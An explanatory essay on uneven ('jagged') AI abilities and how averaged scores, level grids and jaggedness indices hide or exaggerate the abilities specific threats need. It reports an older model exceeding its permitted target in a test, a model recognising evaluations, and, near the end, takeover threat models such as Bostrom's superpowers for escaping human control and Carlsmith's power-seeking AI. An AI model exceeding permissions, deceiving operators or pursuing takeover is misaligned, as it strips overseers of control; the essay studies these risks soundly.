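# Uneven AI abilities and the use of single capability scores in risk analysis

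## What uneven ability means and where single scores enter risk analysis

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are good and bad at different things from people. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and often images, can solve problems that defeat most professional mathematicians and then misjudge whether a car will fit into a gap. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. It matters for the study of AI risk because analysts, companies and journalists often describe a system by one number or level, such as its place on an index or the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, loosely a system that can do almost everything people can), and then use that description to judge how dangerous the system is.

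GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores very high on some tests and far below people on another. By OpenAI's own figures, published in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 522 questions about pictures and short videos that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car will fit between two parked sedans or why a person stopped running after a bus. Astra answered 53.6% correctly at its highest reasoning setting, the best result among 25 models, while twenty human annotators reached 93.1%.

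Part of that gap comes from how the team built the test. Reviewers threw out about 85% of the draft questions, many because people could reasonably disagree about the answer, so a high human score was almost guaranteed. But this doesn't explain the models' low score. Only 5% of the models' failures came from faulty logic. Most of the others came from misreading what was in the scene or failing to infer what it implied.

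OpenAI has since released a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the weak spots are less severe on some tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When the scoring required consistent success across repeated runs and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model, which Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, scored 92.4%. The set consists of questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so it probably overstates how often these systems fail at easy tasks in general.

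### Uneven compared with whom?

A list of test scores cannot show jaggedness by itself, because a system with 60% on one exam and 90% on another may have sat one hard exam and one easy one. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, therefore compare each result with what people achieve on the same task. No single person is good at everything, and even the average performance of a large population varies across tasks. A system is jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human one. A model that is strong where people are strong and weak where people are weak is smooth in this sense, and so is a model that trails people by the same margin on every task.

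The choice of comparison group matters. The average adult is a sensible comparison for judging parking spaces, but if the worry is break-ins to computer networks, Morris and colleagues would compare the model with expert programmers. An ability far above the system's own general level is a spike, and one far below it is a valley. The system's capability floor is the level it reaches on all or nearly all the abilities tested.

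Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the word "jaggedness" to a 2023 experiment with management consultants that Ethan Mollick co-authored, and credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with helping to spread it. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, argues that the comparison with people is more than a convention, because human institutions have long experience with uneven human abilities but none with a system that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging the intentions of the person asking.

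### Scores, profiles and threats

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Its result depends on both the model and the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with a neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

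An aggregate score combines many benchmark results into one number. A well-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, on which Astra leads with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, from the rival company Anthropic, with 164. A capability profile gives separate scores for different abilities. When Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject, Astra had a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Despite its lower aggregate score, Fable 5.1 is ahead in software engineering, which arguably bears more directly on hacking than mathematics does.

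Some researchers build profiles specifically to assess danger. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, has one entry for each stage of a path to misuse. The last entry records both how often the model produces nothing useful in response to a harmful request and how severe its answers are when it complies. Severity alone would not distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does.

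Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and weaker model than Astra, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. A ranking based on capability alone would have rated Astra the riskier of the two. However, this is one test by the company that sells both models, and the blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra as highly "evaluation aware", meaning that it is prone to recognise when it is being tested. Its result may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

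A threat model is an account of how an AI system could bring about a particular harm, including who acts, by what steps, and under what conditions. Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI system to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. The system has to find a way in and work unnoticed long enough to reach files the hospital cannot do without. Those abilities are prerequisites, meaning the threat is not possible without them. Skill at bargaining is not a prerequisite, since the gang can negotiate for itself. If the AI system acts with no human partner, bargaining becomes a prerequisite too, so the abilities the AI needs can differ even when the harm is the same.

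### Trigger, forecast, ranking

Measures of general ability do three jobs in arguments about risk.

One way a single score enters risk analysis is as a trigger, where the danger is said to begin when AI reaches a certain level, such as AGI. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* spends most of its length arguing against waiting for AGI before worrying. But it accepts that some risks do depend on AGI, including loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system.

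People disagree about when the trigger has been met. At Astra's launch, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might one day look back on this model as the moment when someone created AGI. Live Science reports that the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra had the near-perfect result, do not accept that saturating their test proves this, since closed puzzle environments leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world. If loss of control becomes possible at AGI, then whether it became possible in September 2026 depends on how AGI is defined, and no new fact about what Astra can do to its operators would settle the question.

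An analyst can also use a general score as a forecast, by treating the expected date of AGI as the date of the risk. *The Dangers of AGI*, a forum post, likens present language models to machine guns and AGI to the atom bomb, and predicts that on fast timelines the dangerous capabilities will arrive in two to five years. The post disclaims any rigorous statement about general intelligence, but it still uses one forecast for every threat it lists. Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a more striking example. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner charted growing computing power, with GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and then continued the line to an automated AI researcher. Toner considers this the clearest case of someone expecting jaggedness to go away. She would rather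 ask what order the abilities will arrive in and how much time will pass between them. If automated hacking came years before reliable planning over several months, a single date would be too late for some threats and too early for others.

Aschenbrenner's side replies that once AI can do AI research, it can be put to work on its own weaknesses and quickly fix them. Toner presents this argument without dismissing it. If so, the single date would be roughly right for everything after it, but the argument is less reassuring about what comes before.

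The remaining job is ranking, where the model with the higher score is taken to be the more dangerous one. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe a public dashboard that grades models on four categories of risk from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Users can blend a model's safety score *s* with its general capability *c*, which comes from another aggregate score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

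score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A higher result means a safer grade, and the user sets the weight *w* with a slider. The grade depends only on the model's behaviour on the safety tests at *w* = 0 and only on general capability at *w* = 1, where the most capable model gets the worst grade however it behaves. At *w* = 0.5, two models that both have a safety score of 80 but capability scores of 30 and 50 get results of about 75 and 63.

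The idea behind this is sensible, since a badly behaved model that can do very little is not much of a threat, and the slider was added so that users could see how far a grade depends on it. But *c* does not record which abilities produced it, so a model that gained its points in mathematics loses as much as one that gained them in hacking. Morris and colleagues imagine a Model X that is strong at persuasion but weak on factual accuracy, and a Model Y that is strong at cyber-offence and easy to "jailbreak", or talk out of its safety rules. Which of them is more dangerous depends on the threat, but a single ranking puts them in the same order for every threat.

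### False reassurance and false alarm

An analyst who relies on a general score can err in two directions. One is false reassurance, when a low average or a level short of AGI hides a dangerously strong ability in one field. Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. Its main example is an expert with bad intentions who uses a model with strong biological abilities to develop a weapon. In a February 2026 interview for Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, said that AI may already have dangerous capabilities. He also doubted that AGI would be the next big breakthrough, because AI abilities are so uneven.

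Coey points out that grading a system by its weakest ability can be incautious, even though it looks careful. By the time a very jagged system reaches human level on its worst task, its best abilities are far beyond human level. When a single success is enough, as it often is for an attacker who can keep trying, the system's best performance matters most.

The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which a high average hides the lack of an ability that the threat needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, warns that strong results on a reasoning task do not establish reliable planning, tool use, adaptation or execution. Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may be a specialist that needs people to bridge its gaps, which arguably makes it less likely to escape control than a smoother one. Astra is at the top of Epoch's index,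 but a threat in which it guides a novice's hands through laboratory work over a video link would rely on its ability to read physical scenes. It scored 53.6% on that part of the *Humanity's Sixth Sense* test, against 94.9% for people. Such a weakness offers only limited reassurance, because Guo and colleagues found that giving models tools to manipulate the images narrowed the gap, though it did not close it, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that several moderate abilities can support effective action in a suitable workflow.

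The sources disagree on how many abilities a catastrophe requires. Morris and colleagues write that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on one narrow skill and require reasoning, coding and domain knowledge together. Transformer argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous field is enough. Much of this disagreement depends on who is acting. Transformer's attacker is already an expert who can do the planning and physical work and exercise judgement, so the AI has to supply only what he lacks. The AI has to supply more when the attacker is a novice or no human is involved.

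A general score can still be useful. Morris and colleagues themselves treat a rising capability floor as an early warning because they think dangerous spikes are more likely to emerge from a higher floor. They also doubt that a model with a very low floor can do much damage, whatever its spikes. Both views depend on how abilities move together, which evidence can help establish. The question is whether the abilities a given threat requires rise with a general score closely enough for the score to stand in for them, or whether analysts must identify those abilities for each threat and check that a system has all of them at once.

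## What averages, level grids and measures of spread keep and lose

The way researchers build a general score partly determines whether it can stand in for the abilities a threat requires. Some place a system on a scale of levels, some average its results, and some measure how uneven the results are. Each method loses different information, so each carries a different risk of false reassurance or false alarm.

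### Levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade a system on how well it performs compared with people and on whether it covers a limited set of tasks or a wide range. The lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, also led the later paper on jaggedness. The examples in this table are the team's own.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
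|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5 Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

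Earlier versions called the fourth level "Virtuoso". The percentiles are relative only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent adults rather than that of all adults.

A system gets a general level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so the level is a minimum over most tasks rather than an average. In September 2023 the team judged that the language models of the day were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging overall.

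Suppose this rule is applied to a test with ten tasks, and a system must reach a level on eight of them to earn it. A system that is Superhuman at three tasks, Competent at five and Emerging at two is Competent or better at eight, so its general level is Competent, or level 2. If its three Superhuman results fell to Competent, its general level would still be 2. Two systems at the same level can therefore differ greatly in, say, their ability to write code that breaks into networks.

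The same system would drop to Emerging if the rule required nine tasks out of ten. Morris and colleagues don't set the share of tasks required, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. They also leave open which tasks belong in the test. They lean towards including dangerous abilities such as deception and advanced biochemistry, but one dangerous task among a hundred can hardly affect a level that depends on most of them.

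The grid can record a spike if one uses the narrow column as well as the general one. The team does this for language models, which it rates Emerging in the general column and Competent in the narrow column for essays and simple code. This makes the grid a rough profile, and the team recommends that a model's documentation set out its mixture of levels. That mixture will still matter at higher levels. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, defines AGI as the Competent level and notes that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many tasks.

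Morris and colleagues also attach risks to the levels. They expect job displacement to come with Expert AGI. They associate the most extreme dangers with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Below Expert, and for all narrow systems, they think the risk probably comes more from what people do with the AI. This gives analysts several thresholds to watch, which is better than a single AGI date. But a system that was Competent at most tasks and Exceptional at deception would be rated Competent, and an analyst who relied on the level alone would look for the wrong dangers.

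Breadth has only two values in this scheme, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality that rise with the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. At the fourth level, an agent succeeds in most human cognitive domains. This scale measures breadth more finely, but it still counts domains without identifying them.

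### An average of ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a percentage instead of levels. Under its definition, an AI counts as AGI if it can handle at least as wide a range of mental tasks as a well-educated adult and do them at least as well. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The list has ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a total of 100% signifies AGI.

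| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled between the two models, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. That domain covers whether a system can retain what it has recently learnt, such as a user's corrections or the plot of a film. The total uses compensatory scoring, in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it could not retain anything it learnt.

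The total also loses information about the strongest abilities. Marks in each domain stop at the level of a well-educated adult, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure abilities that such people often have, not the combined expertise of all of them. GPT-5 already has 10 out of 10 for mathematics, so Astra, which solves research problems that GPT-5 could not, can't score higher. The cap makes sense for measuring distance from human versatility, which is the score's purpose, but risk analysts can't use the score alone to distinguish superhuman ability in a domain from ordinary competence.

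A score of zero can also exaggerate the obstacle to an attack. The ten batteries try to isolate each ability so that a system can't pass by working around a weakness, but an attacker can benefit from such workarounds. For example, an agent without durable memory may have all the memory a particular attack requires if it can keep notes in a file and reread them.

The weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to prioritize breadth, so speed at simple tasks counts as much as reasoning. The published scores are old. The framework is a collection of tasks that people can mark by hand, not an automatic test that runs on each new release, so GPT-5's 57% should not be taken as Astra's score.

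In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that the ten-domain AGI score, the levels grid and the approach behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, which treats intelligence as efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks, measure three different quantities. On this view, the score is not a more precise version of the grid. He then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds under a definition based on task performance, but not under the grid, the score or the ARC approach. He acknowledges that he chose the definitions and scored them all himself, so the verdicts are open to dispute. Still, any trigger set at AGI is subject to this disagreement over definitions.

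### Making weakness count

An obvious repair is to penalise unevenness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, starts from the ten domain scores and objects that an average lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. (He notes that Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recognise that a weak component can limit the whole.) He replaces the average with a power mean, a family of averages with a dial, *p*, that sets how much strengths may offset weaknesses. For *n* scores s₁ to sₙ:

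AGI_p = [ (1/n) × Σ max(sᵢ, ε)^p ]^(1/p), when p is not 0

AGI_0 = [ Π max(sᵢ, ε) ]^(1/n)

Σ adds the terms, Π multiplies them, and ε is a tiny number that replaces any zero. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At *p* = 0 it gives the geometric mean, the *n*-th root of the product, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For a system with two scores, 90 and 10, these four settings give 50, 30, 18 and 10.

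Fourati also computes an area score, which is the average height of the curve as *p* runs from −1 to 1. His results for the two models are:

| Setting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (average) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Area score | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's score falls from 58 to 0 as the setting changes, mostly because of one domain, long-term memory storage. But the scores in between depend on ε, the value of 0.000001 that Fourati substitutes for GPT-5's zero. A true geometric mean is zero whenever one of the scores is zero, so without this substitution GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0 instead of 16.

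It also depends on the scale. Fourati's total of 58 is one point above the table that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. If the extra point belongs to working memory, the formula reproduces his 50, 16 and 24, provided that scores run from 0 to 1. The paper defines them as running from 0 to 100, and on that scale the same ε gives a geometric mean of about 10. The reason is that a floor of 0.000001 on a scale of 100 is a hundred times smaller in relative terms, and the tenth root of 100 is about 1.6. (The text of the paper describes the geometric mean as near zero for both models, although its table has 16 for GPT-5.)

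No fact about GPT-5 determines which of these answers is right. Fourati describes ε as a minimal detectable competence, but no set of tests can distinguish a competence of one in a million from zero. A floor of 1% seems at least as defensible, and it would raise the geometric mean to 39 and the area score to about 36.

This weakens the main evidence for the area score. Fourati points out that GPT-5's score of 24 is much closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. He adds that GPT-4's score of 7 is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. But there is no particular reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to agree, and with a floor of 1% the match for GPT-5 would largely disappear.

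To show the value of filling a gap, Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 with the same scores except for 30 instead of zero in long-term memory storage. The ordinary average would rise only three points, to 61, while the geometric mean would jump from 16 to 55. The geometric mean should jump if the missing ability really was holding back everything else, but the size of the jump depends mostly on how far 30% is from the floor chosen to replace zero.

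The power mean has a more basic limitation for risk analysis, which no choice of ε removes. It treats all ten scores alike, so exchanging any two of them leaves the result unchanged at every value of *p*. A system with GPT-5's scores for mathematics and long-term memory storage swapped would remember everything and do no mathematics. It would have the same curve and the same 24 as GPT-5, but would be suited to quite different attacks.

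At the strictest setting, with *p* near minus infinity, GPT-5 scores zero until its memory improves, however much it knows about biology. That score may fairly reflect its generality, which is what Fourati set out to measure. But Coey's warning about grading a system by its weakest ability applies when the score is used to judge danger.

### Measuring the unevenness itself

In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues take a different approach and measure how uneven a system is compared with people. For each task they subtract the human average μ from the model's result *x* and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's results vary. This gives a z-score. A z-score of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person in the comparison group. They then clip extreme values at a limit *C*, for example 3:

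z′ = max( −C, min( C, (x − μ)/σ ) )

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the *N* tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

where z̄′ is their average. A perfectly smooth system has a *J* of 0, and the maximum is *C*.

Their worked example has two tasks: the AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, and ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the AIME, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z-score was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02.

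| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the gap between them. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved more in visual reasoning, its weaker area, than in mathematics. "Smoother" here means that this gap narrowed, even though the model's mathematics also improved.

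*J* is a poor guide to danger for two reasons. First, it doesn't depend on which ability spikes. If the 1.99 were for breaking into computer networks instead of competition mathematics, *J* would still be 1.50. Second, because of clipping, once a spike reaches the limit, further growth in that ability doesn't change *J*, and any progress elsewhere lowers it. Suppose a model has z-scores of 3 for hacking and 0 for visual reasoning, and its successor has 8 and 1. With clipping at 3, *J* falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the successor looks smoother. Without clipping, *J* would rise from 1.5 to 3.5.

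Morris and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. They call the ceiling somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to something meaningful, such as the 99th or 99.9th human percentile, which correspond to z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1. This would make the ceiling easier to interpret, but all scores above it would still count the same. They have good reason to clip scores, since a single enormous value, or a task that people cannot do at all, would otherwise dominate the index. However, clipping also hides the size of such spikes, which is what a risk analyst most needs to see.

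Removing the clip wouldn't always help, since the test itself may have a ceiling. The AIME has 15 questions, and a perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.5. Gemini 3 Pro already scored 14.25 out of 15.

The choice of comparison group also changes *J*. The mathematics scores compare the models with people the team describes as experts, while the puzzle scores compare them with ordinary participants. If the mathematics comparison used average adults instead, the z-scores would be far higher and both models would look more jagged. The team uses the two tests only to illustrate the method, and calls for research on how such measures relate to risks. It presents the index as a companion to the full profile, and expects a single number to lose some of the profile's detail.

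### Keeping the scores apart

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, gives no overall score. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

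Their protocol has three steps. Testers run the system on a broad range of private tasks that an outside party has checked. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Then, for each faculty, they work out what share of the people the system outperforms. The result is a profile, which might place a system above 95% of people in reasoning and below most of them in attention. Swapping the scores of two faculties would change this profile but not the power mean or *J*.

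Such a profile still contains averages. Executive functions include planning and inhibition, the ability to hold back a response. A system that plans very well but rarely inhibits responses could get a middling score for executive functions, and an analyst who cares about long-range planning would not see its strength there. Burnell and colleagues say that the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine its tasks, though they suggest that a more sophisticated statistical model could be more robust. Either method loses some information about differences within a faculty.

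The human sample creates another ceiling. A system that outperforms 99% of adults with a secondary education might perform like a competent professional or better than any human alive. That difference determines whether it could break into a well-defended network.

The faculties are also not the specific abilities needed to carry out a threat. Someone building a biological weapon needs to know how to culture a pathogen, which is a much more specific requirement than "attention". Morris and colleagues discuss a trade-off in choosing what to profile. Lists of cognitive abilities have a manageable ten to twenty entries and a basis in psychology, but without further research it is hard to tell whether a peak in one of them has any practical effect. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret but very long. One American catalogue has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000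 skills. Any shortlist drawn from them is partly arbitrary, and a list with too few entries can hide a spike just as an average does.

Even the ten entries differ between teams. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They want testers to measure it separately across all the faculties.

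So far the framework is a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the authors find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also say that a profile does not replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it, and that propensities need separate tests.

### Scores without equal units

Even the numbers in a perfect profile may be misleading. In *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one point on a benchmark may be a small step in ability or a huge one, and the scale doesn't show which. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to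 conclude that he is 50% better.

Lewis makes the same complaint about more sophisticated measures. Elo ratings, which come from chess, give real units of winning odds, but being a thousand times likelier to win a coding contest doesn't make a system a thousand times better at writing software. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets its intervals from a modelling assumption. The research organisation METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. Hours seem a more natural unit, but if equal numbers of hours were equal amounts of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, two consecutive models from Anthropic, would be a bigger advance than everything before it. Lewis thinks the hours more likely reflect how difficulty for people happens to increase with task length.

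This matters for the measures above because they add, subtract and divide. Averaging assumes that ten points of memory are worth ten points of mathematics. Using *J* assumes that a standard deviation means the same on every task. Fourati describes GPT-5's 24 as a roughly threefold improvement on GPT-4's 7, but that ratio requires units that support ratios, and moving the scale's floor would change it.

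Unequal units can reverse a ranking. Suppose System A scores 90 on hacking and 10 on planning, and System B scores 50 and 40. A leads on average, 50 to 45. If we instead average the square roots of the scores and square the result to return to the original scale, A gets 40 and B about 45. B now ranks first, although A still leads on hacking and B on planning. This is Fourati's formula with *p* = 0.5. Choosing *p* therefore amounts to choosing the units, and if Lewis is right, we can't tell from the tests alone which choice is correct.

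Scores can still indicate which of two models is better. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier forum post, uses FrontierMath as its example. A model that solves half the problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't measure by how much. The post recommends tracking important milestones separately instead of combining them into one number. Even the ranking is uncertain, because a set of hacking puzzles is only a stand-in for hacking. *General capability* treats a higher score as an argument, not proof, that one model is better.

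The levels grid largely avoids this problem in its individual ratings, which depend only on whether a system does better than a given share of skilled people. However, it loses the spikes in ability when it combines the ratings across tasks. A requirement such as "at least as good as a professional at finding software flaws" also depends only on rank order, and an analyst can check several such requirements one by one without deciding how to weigh planning against hacking.

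## The argument for listing the abilities a threat requires

Checking requirements one by one produces separate results, which must then be combined into a judgement about the threat. People who favour lists of abilities mostly use two rules to do this, whether or not they state them. A pathway, or route to a harm, is open only if every ability it needs reaches its threshold, the level at which the step that depends on that ability can work. The harm is possible if at least one pathway is open.

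### "And" within a pathway, "or" between pathways

Write aⱼ for a system's level on ability *j*, and tᵢⱼ for the level of that ability that pathway *i* needs. Then:

pathway *i* is open if aⱼ ≥ tᵢⱼ for every ability *j* it needs

the harm is possible if pathway 1, or pathway 2, or any other pathway is open

A pathway's capability conjunction is the set of abilities it requires, with a threshold for each. The thresholds are non-compensatory, meaning that a surplus in one ability can't make up for a shortfall in another.

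An invented example makes the difference from an average plain. Suppose a threat has one pathway, and two models have these scores out of 100:

| Ability | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 70 | 75 | 40 |
| Cyber skill | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Persuasion | 60 | 62 | 90 |
| Seven other abilities | none | 20 each | 90 each |
| Average of all ten | | 36.2 | 84.5 |

Only Model A can carry out the threat, although Model B's average is more than twice as high. An analyst who ranked the two by their averages would overestimate the threat from B and underestimate the threat from A.

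Other general scores have the same problem. Sorted from lowest to highest, A's ten scores are 20 seven times, then 62, 75 and 85, while B's are 40, 85, then 90 eight times. B is higher at every position, so no score that treats the ten abilities alike and never falls when an ability improves can put A above B. This includes the average, the capability floor, the levels grid and Fourati's power mean at every setting.

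Averaging only the three relevant abilities doesn't work either. B's average on those three is 71.7, and the average of the three thresholds is 70, so B would pass. The 30 points by which it exceeds the persuasion threshold offset the 30 points by which it falls short in planning.

Unequal units don't matter here either. If someone stretched the planning scale so that 40 became 60 and 70 became 90, B would still fall short.

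If a person who can plan at level 70 or above works with Model B, the pair has everything the threat needs. We can treat this as a second pathway, in which the AI needs only cyber skill of 80 and persuasion of 60. Both models meet these requirements. Similarly, in the hospital ransom threat, the AI didn't need to be able to bargain if the gang did that itself.

The "or" rule makes it much harder to show that a system is safe than to show that it is dangerous, because one open pathway is enough for danger and a safety claim has to rule out every pathway. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers a shortcut for cyber risk. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, starts from the easiest risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. For each one, developers choose proxy tasks that represent what an attacker would have to do, then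 try to show that the AI can't raise an attacker's performance to that of someone in a higher skill tier. An AI that can't help with these risk models presumably can't help with the harder ones.

This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that pathways can be ranked from easy to hard. Suppose one pathway needs planning at 70 and cyber skill at 50, and another needs planning at 30 and cyber skill at 80. Neither is easier than the other. Model B fails the first and passes the second, and a tester who chose the pathway that looks easier for people might choose the wrong one for B.

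A single name for a harm can also cover several pathways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps six risks step by step from the initial hazard to the resulting harm, and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. This separation is useful because the two probably require different abilities. A sudden takeover would seem to require strong strategic and hacking abilities at once, whereas people might gradually hand over control to systems that are merely useful.

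An open pathway means only that the harm is possible. Someone still has to want to cause it, or the system has to have a propensity for it. The sharp thresholds are also a simplification. A model just above a threshold will often fail and one just below will sometimes succeed, so quantitative risk models use probabilities instead.

### Lists of dangerous abilities, from Bostrom onwards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an early list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a post written for an online reading group, summarises the six "superpowers" that he thought might matter to an AI trying to take control of the world:

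- intelligence amplification, for improving itself
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for building military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning the money a takeover would cost

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. He explains what each superpower would be good for but not which ones a takeover needs, so his list is closer to a set of options than a list of requirements. In his main scenario, the AI first becomes good at improving itself and may then develop whatever powers it still lacks.

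The post also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to be to a person what a person is to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were instead what an elephant is to a mouse. In terms of thresholds, his point is that a very high score is dangerous only if it helps with some step in the real world.

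Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a list whose items have to occur together. He was writing for the funder Open Philanthropy about the risk that AI systems permanently disempower humanity, and he focused on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
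- Agentic planning. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness. The model it plans with represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained or kept power over people.

An AI system can have one property without another. Carlsmith counts the game-playing program AlphaGo as an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only a Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify as an agentic planner unless it chooses its outputs to advance some objective.

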